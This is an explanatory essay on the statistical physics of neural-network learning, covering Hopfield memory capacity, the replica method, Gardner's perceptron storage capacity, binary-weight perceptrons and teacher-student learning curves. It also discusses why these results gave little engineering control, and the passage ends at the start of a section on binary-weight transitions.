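# Why the statistical physics of learning of the 1990s gave accurate theory but little engineering control

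## Neural networks, generalization and the physics of disordered systems

The statistical physics of learning, which flourished from the mid-1980s to about 2001, applies the mathematics of disordered magnets to artificial neural networks. Physicists calculated how many items a simple network can store, how many examples it needs to answer new questions correctly, and where its behavior changes abruptly. Mathematicians have since proved many of these results, but the engineers who built working networks seldom used them. The reasons matter again because some researchers hope that a theory of deep learning will help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits their designers intend.

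### The perceptron and its errors

A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest network, the perceptron, has a single unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training means changing the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples.

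A perceptron is trained to output the majority vote of three inputs, each +1 or −1. Its weights start at (0.5, −1, 2). The classic training rule, from the 1950s, changes the weights only after a mistake. It adds the input to the weights if the answer should have been +1 and subtracts it if the answer should have been −1. Example A is the input (+1, +1, −1), whose majority is +1. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 1 − 2 = −2.5, which has the wrong sign, so the rule changes the weights to (1.5, 0, 1). Example B is (+1, −1, −1), whose majority is −1. The sum is now 0.5, which is also wrong, and the weights become (0.5, 1, 2). With these weights the perceptron gets example A wrong again, and a third correction gives (1.5, 2, 1). These weights give the right answer for both examples and for the six other possible inputs, because any two of the weights add up to more than the third.

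The generalization error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new example. If all eight inputs are equally likely, it was 25% before training and after each of the first two corrections, then fell to zero with the third. Reaching zero was partly luck, because a perceptron that copies its second input also fits examples A and B but is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. We therefore want to know the error of a typical perceptron that fits the data, and how that error falls as the number of examples grows. A learning curve plots this fall.

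Whether a perceptron has enough examples depends on how many it has per weight. Two thousand are plenty for a perceptron with a hundred weights but almost nothing for one with a million. Physicists therefore use the load α = P/N, where P is the number of examples and N the number of weights. Here α = 2/3.

### Hopfield's memory and the spin glass

Physicists came to the subject through a different network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The network is a memory that retrieves patterns by content instead of by address. When it starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it settles into the whole pattern.

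The model has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1 in the notation that later became standard, and a coupling between every pair. Storing a pattern adds the product of each pair's values in that pattern to the pair's coupling. During recall, the neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input from all the others. Each neuron is thus a perceptron whose inputs are the other neurons. Because the couplings are symmetric, no update can raise a quantity called the energy, so the network settles into an energy minimum. The storage rule puts these minima at or near the stored patterns.

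Physicists knew this energy function well from the study of magnetism. A spin is an atomic magnet that points up or down. In iron, neighboring spins have lower energy when they agree. In a spin glass, such as a dilute alloy of iron in gold, some pairs have lower energy when they agree and others when they differ, more or less at random. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, and the energy function has many valleys. In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick wrote down a model in which every spin interacts with every other at a random strength, as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* recounts. Hopfield's network has the same form, but its interaction strengths are computed from the patterns. Part of the appeal was that Hopfield reversed the usual problem. Haim Sompolinsky recalled in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics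 roots* (2024) that physicists usually start from the interactions and look for the low-energy states, whereas Hopfield started from the desired states and looked for the interactions.

Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons to see how many patterns they could store. With 5 patterns in 100 neurons, recall was almost always exact. With 15, about half the patterns were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into something quite different. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N, where N is the number of neurons, and attributed it to noise. Each neuron receives a signal from the pattern being recalled and roughly Gaussian interference from the other stored patterns. The variance of this interference grows in proportion to the load α, the number of patterns per neuron. At a load of 0.14, the interference flips only about 0.4% of the neurons, but this simple estimate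 ignores how the flipped neurons affect the neurons they feed into.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, took the feedback into account. They found that three numbers describe a large network: m, its overlap with the pattern in recall (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none); q, how firmly the neurons have frozen into fixed values; and r, the strength of the interference from the other patterns. When the updates contain no randomness, which physicists call zero temperature, the overlap must satisfy

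m = erf( m / √(2αr) ),

where erf, the error function, gives the probability that Gaussian noise stays within a given range. Setting m and r to 1 on the right-hand side recovers Hopfield's estimate. With the feedback included, r climbs to about 1.5 near the limit. Above α = 0.138 no solution survives except m = 0. Just below, m is 0.967, which means that about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Recall therefore does not fade out. It goes from nearly perfect to nothing at one value of the load, a phase transition in the same sense as the loss of magnetism in heated iron, as Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, explains.

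The calculation also resolved an apparent contradiction between two limits on storage. Others had shown that the stored patterns are exactly stable only if P is below N/(2 ln N), or about 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Amit and colleagues derived that limit too. If one or two errors per hundred neurons are acceptable, the limit rises to 138.

### Fixed data and a few averages

The patterns in this calculation are random but stay fixed while the neurons change, which physicists call quenched disorder. The numbers m, q and r are order parameters, averages that summarize the thousands of neuron values. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural networks*, a review of the field, how both ideas carry over from memory to learning. In learning, the weights change and the training data are the quenched disorder. A typical order parameter is the overlap between the weights of the network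 being trained and those of another network that supplied the answers.

Exact results require a limit in which P and N both go to infinity with their ratio fixed. If P stayed at ten while N grew, the interference would vanish and leave nothing to calculate, and if P grew much faster than N, the memory would fail. At a fixed ratio, the interference stays about equally strong as N grows. The differences between random data sets also average out, so an average over all data sets describes almost every one of them.

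### The replica method

The central quantity in many of these calculations is a volume, Z, which in learning is the share of all possible weight settings that fit the P examples. Elizabeth Gardner's calculation of this volume for the perceptron, in 1987–88, began this line of work. Z is random because it depends on the data, and its average can be far from its typical value. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, 999 data sets in a thousand give Z = 1 and the last gives a million. The average is about 1,001, which is far from both values. The average of log₁₀ Z is 0.006, close to the typical value of 0. The theory therefore needs the average of the logarithm, which is very hard to calculate because Z is a sum over countless configurations.

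The replica identity goes around this. With angle brackets for the average over data sets,

⟨log Z⟩ = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) · log ⟨Zⁿ⟩.

To average the logarithm of Z, physicists average its n-th power, take the logarithm, divide by n, and let n shrink to zero. The average is easier to calculate when n is a whole number. Z³, for instance, describes three copies ("replicas") of the system with the same data, and averaging over the data leaves an expression in the overlaps between the copies. For large N, one set of overlaps dominates. Physicists find that set, use it to get a formula in n, and then set n to zero.

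The identity is sound, but physicists derive the formula for whole numbers of copies, n, and then use it near n = 0, where they have not derived it. Values at the whole numbers do not determine a function between them, because one can add sin(πn), which is zero at every whole number, without changing any of the computed values. The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) call the method heuristic for this reason, and *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* ends its recipe with the advice to "cross our finger in taking the limit". The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, the reverse of the order in the definition. Finally, it needs a guess about the overlaps, usually that they are the same for every pair of copies, which physicists call replica symmetry.

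That last guess can be wrong, and Amit and colleagues said so about their own solution. Its entropy at zero temperature is negative, which is impossible for the logarithm of a number of states. But the entropy is only about −0.0014 per neuron at the capacity limit, and they expected that correcting the guess would change little. They were right. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, lists later capacity values of 0.1379 with replica symmetry and 0.1382 without it.

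Rigorous proofs came slowly. *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, 2000) proved that the memory works up to a load of at least 0.113. *Free energy of the Hopfield model* (Ali, Boursier and colleagues, November 2026) proved a formula for the model's free energy, which is log Z per neuron up to a constant, at every temperature and load. This formula does not prove the predicted capacity of 0.138, because the free energy depends on the lowest valleys, and between loads of 0.051 and 0.138 the stored patterns sit in valleys that are stable but not the lowest.

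### Typical data and worst-case data

Engineers had another theory of generalization to hand. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published its core in Moscow in 1971. VC theory rates a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with N weights this is N. A standard form of their bound then holds with probability at least 95%: whatever weights the training arrives at, the generalization error exceeds the error on the training examples by no more than

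√( [N(ln(2P/N) + 1) + ln 80] / P ).

The bound assumes only that the training examples and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution can be anything, and P need not be large. But the bound is loose. With 100 weights and 1,000 examples, the formula gives 0.64, which is uninformative because random guessing is wrong only half the time. Lowering that figure to 0.1 takes about 85,000 examples. Sharper versions exist for perceptrons that make no training errors, but they are also upper bounds, and the actual error may be far lower.

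Typical-case analysis assumes much more. It fixes a probability distribution over data sets (an ensemble), such as independent coin tosses for every input, and takes N to be very large. Under these assumptions, it gives the error itself, including constants, for almost every data set in the ensemble.

In Hopfield's memory model, the worst case can be far from the typical one. If two stored patterns agree on every neuron but one, their contributions to that neuron's couplings cancel exactly. The neuron then gets no input from the rest, and the network cannot distinguish the two patterns. So two patterns are too many in the worst case, while a thousand neurons can typically store 138 random ones. Someone building such a network can ignore the worst case if the patterns are random, but not if they are near-duplicates.

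The ensemble can matter in less obvious ways. In *The solution of the Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns*, Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2026) changed only the entries of the patterns, replacing the ±1 values with draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. With this change, the model has no retrieval phase at any positive load. Correlations between patterns also change the capacity, and Stojnic needed a new calculation to find out by how much. Hopfield justified the usual choice by suggesting that a brain that coded its signals efficiently before storing them would produce patterns that look random. This is a reasonable hope about brains, but it wasn't based on measurements of real data.

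### Explanation, prediction and control

Explaining an observation is different from predicting a number. Hopfield saw recall break down at around 15 patterns per hundred neurons, and the feedback of errors explains why the breakdown is sudden. A theory can also predict numbers that simulations can test, such as 0.138 for the load or 1.5% for the errors.

A theory gives engineering control when builders can work out from it which setting to change, and by how much, to get the result they want in a real system. The Hopfield theory gives a little control. Hopfield noted that when neurons take the values 0 and 1, a good choice of each neuron's threshold doubles the storage at a given accuracy. The capacity formula also gives the network size needed, about 3,600 neurons for 500 random patterns. That prediction is accurate, but a builder with 500 photographs cannot use it, because photographs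 are not independent and random. It is also not obvious that the network is worth building, since a thousand neurons need about half a million couplings to store 138,000 bits, which would fit in a plain list. A theory can give control without accuracy, since a bound too loose to predict any error rate can still help a builder find the right setting.

### From 1982 to 2001

- **1982:** Hopfield publishes the memory model.
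- **1985–87:** Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky compute its capacity.
- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams train networks with one or two hidden layers by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, credit it with part of the revival of interest in neural networks.
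- **1987–88:** Gardner, partly with Bernard Derrida, computes the capacity of the perceptron.
- **1989:** Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard do the same for weights that can only be +1 or −1.
- **1990–92:** Several groups compute exact learning curves for one network that learns from another, and find sudden jumps to perfect generalization.
- **1993–95:** Physicists extend the calculations to networks with two layers and to the course of training itself.
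- **Mid-1990s:** Enthusiasm for neural networks fades outside physics.
- **2001:** Andreas Engel and Christian Van den Broeck gather the results in a textbook, *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*.

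## How many random patterns can a perceptron store?

Hopfield's storage rule can store up to 0.138 random patterns per neuron. Elizabeth Gardner asked how many a memory could store with the best possible couplings, whatever rule produced them. Her answer, in *The space of interactions in neural network models* (1988) and, with Bernard Derrida, in *Optimal storage properties of neural network models* (1988), was two per neuron, about fourteen times as many as with Hopfield's rule.

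A network stores a pattern if every neuron keeps the value it has in that pattern. Gardner let the coupling from neuron A to neuron B differ from the coupling from B to A, so each neuron has its own weights. Mézard (1989) points out in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that the conditions on different neurons can then be treated separately. Each neuron must reproduce its value from the values of the others, and in random patterns its values are coin tosses. Storing random patterns in the network is therefore the same problem as fitting random labels with a single perceptron.

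### The volume of solutions

Take P inputs x, each a list of N random entries of +1 or −1, and toss a coin for each label y. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so we can fix the length of the weight vector w by requiring its squared entries to add up to N. The possible weight vectors then form a sphere in N dimensions. Gardner required each example to satisfy

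y (w·x) / √N ≥ κ,

where w·x is the weighted sum. With κ = 0 the perceptron only has to get the sign right. A positive κ, the margin, keeps the weighted sum away from zero, so that small changes to the input do not flip the answer. In a memory, as Mézard notes, a larger margin lets the network recover a pattern from a more damaged copy.

Z is the share of the sphere that satisfies all P conditions. At κ = 0 each example rules out half of the sphere, and because the labels are coin tosses, the average of Z is exactly 2⁻ᴾ. This average never reaches zero, so it cannot show where solutions run out. Finding that point requires the average of log Z, which Gardner calculated using the replica method.

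For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the share of all sets of n weight vectors in which every vector fits every example. For a fixed set and a random example, the n weighted sums, each divided by √N, are Gaussian with variance 1 when N is large. The correlation between any two sums is the overlap of their weight vectors, wᵃ·wᵇ/N. The data therefore enter the calculation only through the overlaps.

Now assume replica symmetry, with one overlap q for every pair. Each weighted sum then splits into a part common to all the copies, −t√q, and an independent part with variance 1 − q, where t is a standard Gaussian number. Once t is known, the copies fit the example independently of each other, each with probability H((κ + t√q)/√(1 − q)), where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x. Letting n go to zero gives

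⟨log Z⟩ / N = min over q of { ½ log(1 − q) + q / (2(1 − q)) + α ∫ Dt log H( (κ + t√q) / √(1 − q) ) }.

Here ∫ Dt is the average over t. The first two terms measure how much of the sphere is available to copies with overlap q, and the last term measures how much fitting the examples reduces it. The minimum over q is an oddity of the method. For whole numbers of copies, one looks for the largest term, but the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, is negative when n is between 0 and 1, which turns the maximum over q into a minimum.

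The value of q at the minimum is the overlap between two typical solutions. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes how this overlap is near 0 at low load, when the solutions spread over much of the sphere, and approaches 1 as the load nears capacity.

The case of κ = 0 and a load of about 0.84 is easy to work out by hand because the minimum is at q = ½, where the argument of H is t. H(t) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its logarithm averages −1. The first two terms add up to 0.153, and the total is 0.153 − 0.839 = −0.686. For a perceptron with 100 weights and 84 random examples, the typical share of solutions is roughly e^(−68.6), or 2 × 10⁻³⁰. The average share is 2⁻⁸⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁶, tens of thousands of times larger.

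### The load at which the volume vanishes

To find the capacity, let q approach 1. The argument of H becomes very large wherever t is above −κ, and for large x, log H(x) is close to −x²/2. Other values of t contribute almost nothing, and neither does ½ log(1 − q). The expression in braces becomes

[ 1 − α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)² ] / (2(1 − q)).

If the bracket is positive, the expression shoots up as q approaches 1, so the minimum is at some smaller q and solutions fill a positive volume. If the bracket is negative, the expression falls without limit and no volume is left. The capacity is the load at which the bracket changes sign:

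1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)².

At κ = 0, the Gaussian-weighted integral of t² covers only positive t, so it equals half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or ½, and α_c = 2. Requiring a larger margin lowers the capacity to 0.96 at κ = 0.5 and 0.52 at κ = 1.

Replica symmetry is a safe guess here because the solutions form a single connected region. If two weight vectors fit the data with margin κ, any mixture of them does too. The mixture is too short to lie on the sphere, but rescaling it to the right length only increases the margins, as long as κ is not negative. Mézard rederived Gardner's result without replicas by the cavity method, which adds one example or one weight to a very large system and requires the system's statistics to stay the same. The derivation also showed that replica symmetry in this problem assumes that different weights are almost uncorrelated among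 the solutions, and so are the margins of different examples.

### Cover's count

Thomas Cover had found the factor of two in 1965, without physics, by counting. Let C(P, N) be the number of ways to label P points that a perceptron with N weights can reproduce. Add one more point. Every labeling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a plane that separates the old points correctly can pass exactly through the new one. Passing through that point uses up one of the plane's N degrees of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) labelings are of this kind. Hence C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1), which gives

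C(P, N) = 2 × [ sum over k from 0 to N − 1 of "P − 1 choose k" ].

With N = 5 and P = 10 this is 2 × (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126) = 512, half of the 1,024 possible labelings. The share of labelings a perceptron can reproduce equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 coin tosses, so it is one half whenever P = 2N. As N grows, the share falls more steeply around that point. With 100 weights, a perceptron can fit random labels 93% of the time at a load of 1.8 and 9% of the time at 2.2. With 1,000 weights, it fails about once in a million at 1.8 and succeeds about once in 100,000 at 2.2.

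The count also gives different limits for the worst case and the typical case. Up to P = N, a perceptron can produce every labeling, so its VC dimension is N. Just beyond N, some labelings become impossible, but in a large perceptron they stay extremely rare until P is close to 2N.

Cover's argument assumes only that the inputs are in general position, meaning that no N of them lie in a common hyperplane through the origin. Gardner's method requires random inputs, but it also handles margins, biased patterns and other kinds of weights. Simulations agree with both. *On non-negative solutions to large systems of random linear equations* (2019) reports a capacity of 2.001 ± 0.004, extrapolated to infinite size from an equivalent problem.

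### Weights of plus or minus one

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, studied a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The reason they gave was that a real device would code each weight in a few bits, and one bit is the extreme case.

A perceptron with N one-bit weights has only 2ᴺ weight settings. Each random example rules out half of them on average, so the average number that fit P examples is 2^(N − P), which is close to zero once P exceeds N by more than a few. The capacity, the largest ratio P/N that the perceptron can store, therefore cannot exceed 1. Information theory gives the same bound, because N one-bit weights cannot store more than N random one-bit labels.

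Gardner and Derrida had already applied the replica-symmetric calculation to this case. The logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, comes out as the stationary value over q and a second parameter r of

−½ r(1 − q) + ∫ Dz log(2 cosh(z√r)) + α ∫ Dt log H( (κ + t√q) / √(1 − q) ).

The last term is the same as before, but the first two now count the corners of a cube instead of measuring a sphere. Taking the limit q → 1, as before, gives a capacity of 4/π, about 1.27, which is impossible. Gardner and Derrida recognized this and showed that replica symmetry must fail.

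The algebra was correct. Nakajima (2025) proved in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* that the equations for q and r have exactly one solution below a certain load and none at or above it. That load is 2/π times Gardner's capacity for continuous weights, so it equals 4/π at κ = 0. The mistake was to take q → 1 as the sign that no weight settings could store the patterns. With continuous weights, the settings that store the patterns occupy a region on a sphere, which can shrink indefinitely, but with binary weights their number cannot fall below one without becoming zero. The logarithm of that number, the entropy, reaches zero at a load of 0.83, where q is only 0.56, and the formula makes it negative at higher loads.

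Krauth and Mézard supported the lower number with a geometrical argument. The 2ᴺ binary weight settings are points on Gardner's sphere. If their positions are independent of the data, the region of continuous solutions should contain about one of them when it has shrunk to a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of the sphere. By Gardner's formula, this happens at a load of 0.85. Binary solutions thus disappear while the continuous ones are still far apart, with a typical overlap of about 0.5.

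Krauth and Mézard then repeated the replica calculation with two overlaps instead of one, the first step of a scheme for breaking replica symmetry that Giorgio Parisi had devised for spin glasses. This gave a capacity of 0.83, exactly the load at which the entropy from the earlier calculation vanishes. The available simulations, all of small systems, gave 0.75 ± 0.05, which they called marginally compatible with their result. They said only that their solution might be exact.

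### Which formulas have proofs

For continuous weights, Maria Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's capacity formula in 2003 for every margin κ ≥ 0. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gave a simpler proof. Both proofs rely on convexity, the property that any mixture of two solutions is also a solution.

Binary weights have no such property, and the proof took 37 years. In the late 1990s Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Michel Talagrand, showed that the capacity is above 0 and below 1, in each case by at least some fixed amount. In *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019), Xu proved that the change from solvable to unsolvable is abrupt, but did not determine where it happens. (Mathematicians call the binary perceptron the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets.) The obstacle was that the typical number of solutions is exponentially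 smaller than the average.

Ding and Sun got around it in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018). They fixed an approximation to the center of the set of solutions, took averages given that approximation, and showed that solutions exist below the predicted load. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that none exist above it. Each proof assumed that an explicit function is negative over the required range. Numerical plots suggested this but did not prove it. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, removed both assumptions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer represents each number by a range guaranteed to contain it. The paper also corrected some constants in Ding and Sun's preprint. The predicted capacity at κ = 0 is now proved, and its value lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

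*A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) turned Krauth and Mézard's geometrical argument into a theorem as well. It used the proven results for continuous weights and obtained an upper bound of 0.847 without any numerical assumption.

The 1989 calculation also suggested that the solutions lie far apart. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved a sharper form of this at every positive load. Almost every solution has no other solution within δN sign changes, where δ is a positive number that depends on the load and the margin. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time could hardly find such isolated solutions.

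Yet some algorithms do train binary perceptrons efficiently. Gabrié and colleagues describe numerical evidence that these algorithms end up in rare regions where many solutions lie close together, and calculations suggesting that such solutions generalize better than isolated ones. A volume calculation describes the most numerous solutions, which for binary weights are not the ones that training finds. An exact theory of typical solutions can therefore be wrong about the trained perceptron.

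### Deep networks and random labels

Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2016), at Google, MIT and Berkeley, tried the storage problem on modern networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, though they did not present it that way. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result, without changing the training settings. One network, a small version of Google's Inception design with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels. It classified about 10% of new photographs correctly, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network reached 89%, or 86% when the researchers switched off two common safeguards against overfitting. Networks also fitted random labels when noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, with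 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted more than 95% of the random labels.

The experiment was a problem for worst-case theory because VC-type bounds cannot guarantee better accuracy than guessing for a family of classifiers that can fit every random labeling. The 89% accuracy must therefore depend on something these bounds leave out, such as the structure of real labels or which of the possible solutions training finds.

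The fit was unremarkable, however, by the standards of the storage problem. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits, so the network stored about 166,000 bits in 1.65 million weights, or 0.1 bits per weight, while Gardner's perceptron can store 2 bits per weight. The comparison is loose, because nobody had a capacity formula for the Inception network and its inputs were real photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested networks at a few loads and nearly always found them below capacity, but did not look for the load at which fitting fails.

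Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, argued that the older physics could account for these results. They set out to explain two observations from the experiment. Deep networks easily fit noise, and of the usual remedies only early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, helps much. They described a network by two numbers. One is an effective load, the number of correctly labeled examples divided by the network's effective capacity, so randomizing half the labels halves the load. The other is a temperature, which represents the randomness left in the weights and is higher when training stops earlier.

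In several small networks that physicists had solved, the generalization error changes abruptly when such quantities cross a threshold. Martin and Mahoney expected deep networks to behave the same way. Randomizing labels pushes a network across the threshold into a phase where it fits the training data but fails on new data, and stopping training earlier can bring it back. They also cited a supporting experiment by Liao and colleagues, in which, among networks with equal training error, those first trained on more heavily corrupted labels did worse on new data.

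Martin and Mahoney define load differently from Gardner. In the storage problem, a random label uses up capacity like any other, but they subtract random labels when calculating load. When all the labels are random, Gardner's load is P/N and theirs is zero. The jumps they rely on come from calculations for networks that learn a rule, not from the storage calculation. The capacity formula therefore accounts for the ability to fit noise, but their argument about new data also assumes that a deep network has the same kind of transition as the small networks that have been solved.

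Martin and Mahoney acknowledged that their description was qualitative and left the numbers for later work. They also warned against broad claims about real networks, which have many more settings. They chose their two quantities with builders in mind, since anyone can clean up labels or stop training earlier, but no one can adjust a VC dimension during training. However, they gave no formula for converting a number of training steps into a temperature, and no way to compute the threshold for a given network. A builder with noisy labels can learn from their work to stop training earlier, which was already common practice, but can't learn when to stop.

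### What a builder could do with the capacity

For data that really are random, α_c is a sizing rule. To store 10,000 random patterns, each neuron needs at least 5,000 continuous weights with no margin, about 10,400 with a margin of 0.5, and about 19,200 with a margin of 1. With one-bit weights and no margin, it needs about 12,000. That can be a saving, since 5,000 weights of eight bits each take up 40,000 bits. With continuous weights the builder can also reach the limit, because the training rule from the 1950s finds a solution whenever one exists. (Later algorithms find the solution with the largest margin.)

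Cover's count is also useful on real data, because it assumes so little about the inputs. If a perceptron with 1,000 weights fits 1,500 labels without an error, that is no evidence of a rule behind the labels, because it would almost certainly have fitted coin tosses as well. A perfect fit to 2,200 labels is strong evidence of a rule. But the count adds little if the builder tests the trained perceptron on examples set aside beforehand, because that test shows both whether there is a rule and how often the perceptron gets it wrong.

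The capacity does not determine whether a perceptron can fit a particular real data set. A perceptron can fit the labels at any load if they follow a rule that some perceptron can express, but it cannot fit even two examples if they have the same input and opposite labels. Running the training rule to look for a fit takes little computation and no theory.

Many practical problems also have noisy labels and more examples than a perceptron can fit, so the builder wants the fewest errors instead of none. The theory is much harder in this case because, as Györgyi (2001) explains in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, replica symmetry fails above capacity even for continuous weights. Minimizing the number of errors is also NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Györgyi calculated the typical number of errors with Parisi's full scheme,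 and the result differed only slightly from that of the simpler, invalid solution, so the correct theory would have changed a builder's estimate very little despite the great effort it required.

Physicists and mathematicians have since moved the calculation closer to real data. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) replaced each pattern with a set of points, such as all the views of one object, and derived a capacity for such sets. In *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026), Camilli, Contucci and colleagues treated inputs that form two Gaussian clouds, one for each label. They proved upper and lower bounds on the average log-volume and found numerically that the bounds coincide in several cases with standard training objectives. When the bounds coincide, the training and generalization errors follow from them. The result still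 covers only a single perceptron and two round clouds of data. To find the capacity of a network like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, a builder would have to add randomly labeled photographs until training failed. That test would show how much noise the network can memorize, but not how well it will do on real labels.

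## Learning from a teacher: exact learning curves and sudden transitions

Random labels give a perceptron nothing to generalize from. To study generalization, physicists replaced them with labels from a second perceptron, the teacher. The teacher has fixed weights w* and labels each random input x with the sign of w*·x. The student is a perceptron with its own weights w, trained only on the P inputs and their labels. Gardner and Derrida introduced this setup in 1989. The generalization error ε is the probability that student and teacher give a new input different labels.

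At any load, some student can fit the examples, because the teacher's own weights do. The load affects which other weights also fit and how often they give wrong answers.

### From an angle to an error rate

If both weight vectors are scaled so that the squared entries of each add up to N, their overlap R = w·w*/N is the cosine of the angle between them. Biehl (2021) shows in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* that R alone determines the error if the input entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The two weighted sums are then Gaussian for large N, as in Gardner's calculation, with correlation R, and the perceptrons disagree when the sums have opposite signs.

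The probability of this follows from a picture. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors matters, and every direction in that plane is equally likely. Each perceptron divides the plane with a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at the angle θ = arccos R. Student and teacher disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ each, out of a full turn of 2π, so

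ε = 2θ / 2π = arccos(R) / π.

An untrained student has R = 0 and is wrong half the time. At R = 0.9 the error is 14%, and at R = 0.99 it is still 4.5%. Close to R = 1, the error is about √(2(1 − R))/π, so halving the error requires reducing 1 − R to a quarter of its value.

Biehl describes such inputs as in a sense the worst case, because only the labels carry information about the rule. Real inputs often form clusters that partly match the classes, which can make the task easier than the formula predicts.

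### Three ways to learn from the same examples

Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results. It is Hopfield's storage rule applied to a single neuron. Along the teacher's direction, each example adds √(2/π), or about 0.80, on average, because the label always turns the input toward the teacher's side. P examples therefore add up to 0.80P. In all the other directions the examples are random steps, which together carry the sum a distance of about √(PN) off course. The tangent of the angle between student and teacher is the second length divided by the first, √(π/(2α)). For large α this gives

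ε ≈ 1/√(2πα) ≈ 0.40/√α.

A different student picks at random from all the weight vectors that fit every example. Gardner's volume calculation covers this case with one change, which is that the labels now come from a teacher. If the teacher's weights were themselves a random point on the sphere, nothing in the data distinguishes them from any other weights that fit. The overlap R between student and teacher must then equal the overlap q between two random students. In the notation of the capacity calculation, the solution satisfies

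R = (α/π) √(1 − R) ∫ Dt exp(−Rt²/2) / H(t√R).

As R approaches 1 the integral approaches 2.26, so √(1 − R) is about π/(2.26α) and the error is about 0.62/α.

The best possible student, called Bayes-optimal, classifies each new input by a majority vote of all the consistent weight vectors. When N is large, the vote gives the same answer as a single perceptron whose weights are the average of those vectors. Each consistent vector has a part common to all of them and a random part of its own. Averaging removes the random parts, which raises the overlap with the teacher from R to √R and lowers the error to about 0.44/α. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues give both constants in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* and point out that their ratio is √2.

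At a load of 100, such as 10,000 examples for a perceptron with 100 weights, Hebb's rule gives an error of 4.0%, a random consistent student 0.62%, and the vote 0.44%. To reach an error of 1%, the same perceptron needs about 159,000 examples with Hebb's rule, 6,200 with a random consistent student, and 4,400 with the vote.

With little data, the order is different. At α = 1, the errors are 25% for the vote, 29% for Hebb's rule and 34% for the random consistent student. Hebb's rule makes mistakes on its training examples but does better than the random student on new ones, because at this load a random consistent vector points mostly in directions that the data do not yet constrain. By α = 3, the random student has a lower error than Hebb's rule.

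A builder can use these comparisons without knowing the teacher's weights. After training several perceptrons on the same data, the builder can average their weights. If the perceptrons are random consistent students, averaging five of them reduces the error at large α from 0.62/α to about 0.48/α, which is most of the possible gain. Real training algorithms don't pick students at random, so the gain may differ in practice. But Haussler and colleagues found that the vote keeps its advantage when the distributions of teachers and inputs change and when the examples are noisy.

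The same paper compares the physicists' curves with bounds that use only the VC dimension, which is N here. If the student knows the distribution the teacher was drawn from, then for any distribution of inputs the average error is at most 1/α for the vote and 2/α for the random student. At α = 100 these bounds are 1% and 2%, while the true errors are 0.44% and 0.62%. The bound from the start of the report, which holds for any training method, gives 25%.

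The bounds are tighter still for the total number of mistakes a student makes if it predicts each label before seeing it. Each label carries information in proportion to how uncertain the student was, and the total information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible labelings, which Cover counted. For large α, this limits the random student to about 0.72 N ln α mistakes, while the exact curve gives 0.62 N ln α. For a perceptron with continuous weights, the physicists' calculation lowered the constant by about 15% but did not change the shape of the curve.

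### Why the error jumps when the weights are binary

The learning curve changes shape when the teacher's weights can only be +1 or −1 and the student knows this. In 1990, Györgyi found that the error of such a student can drop suddenly to zero. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung separately found the same thing that year in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*.

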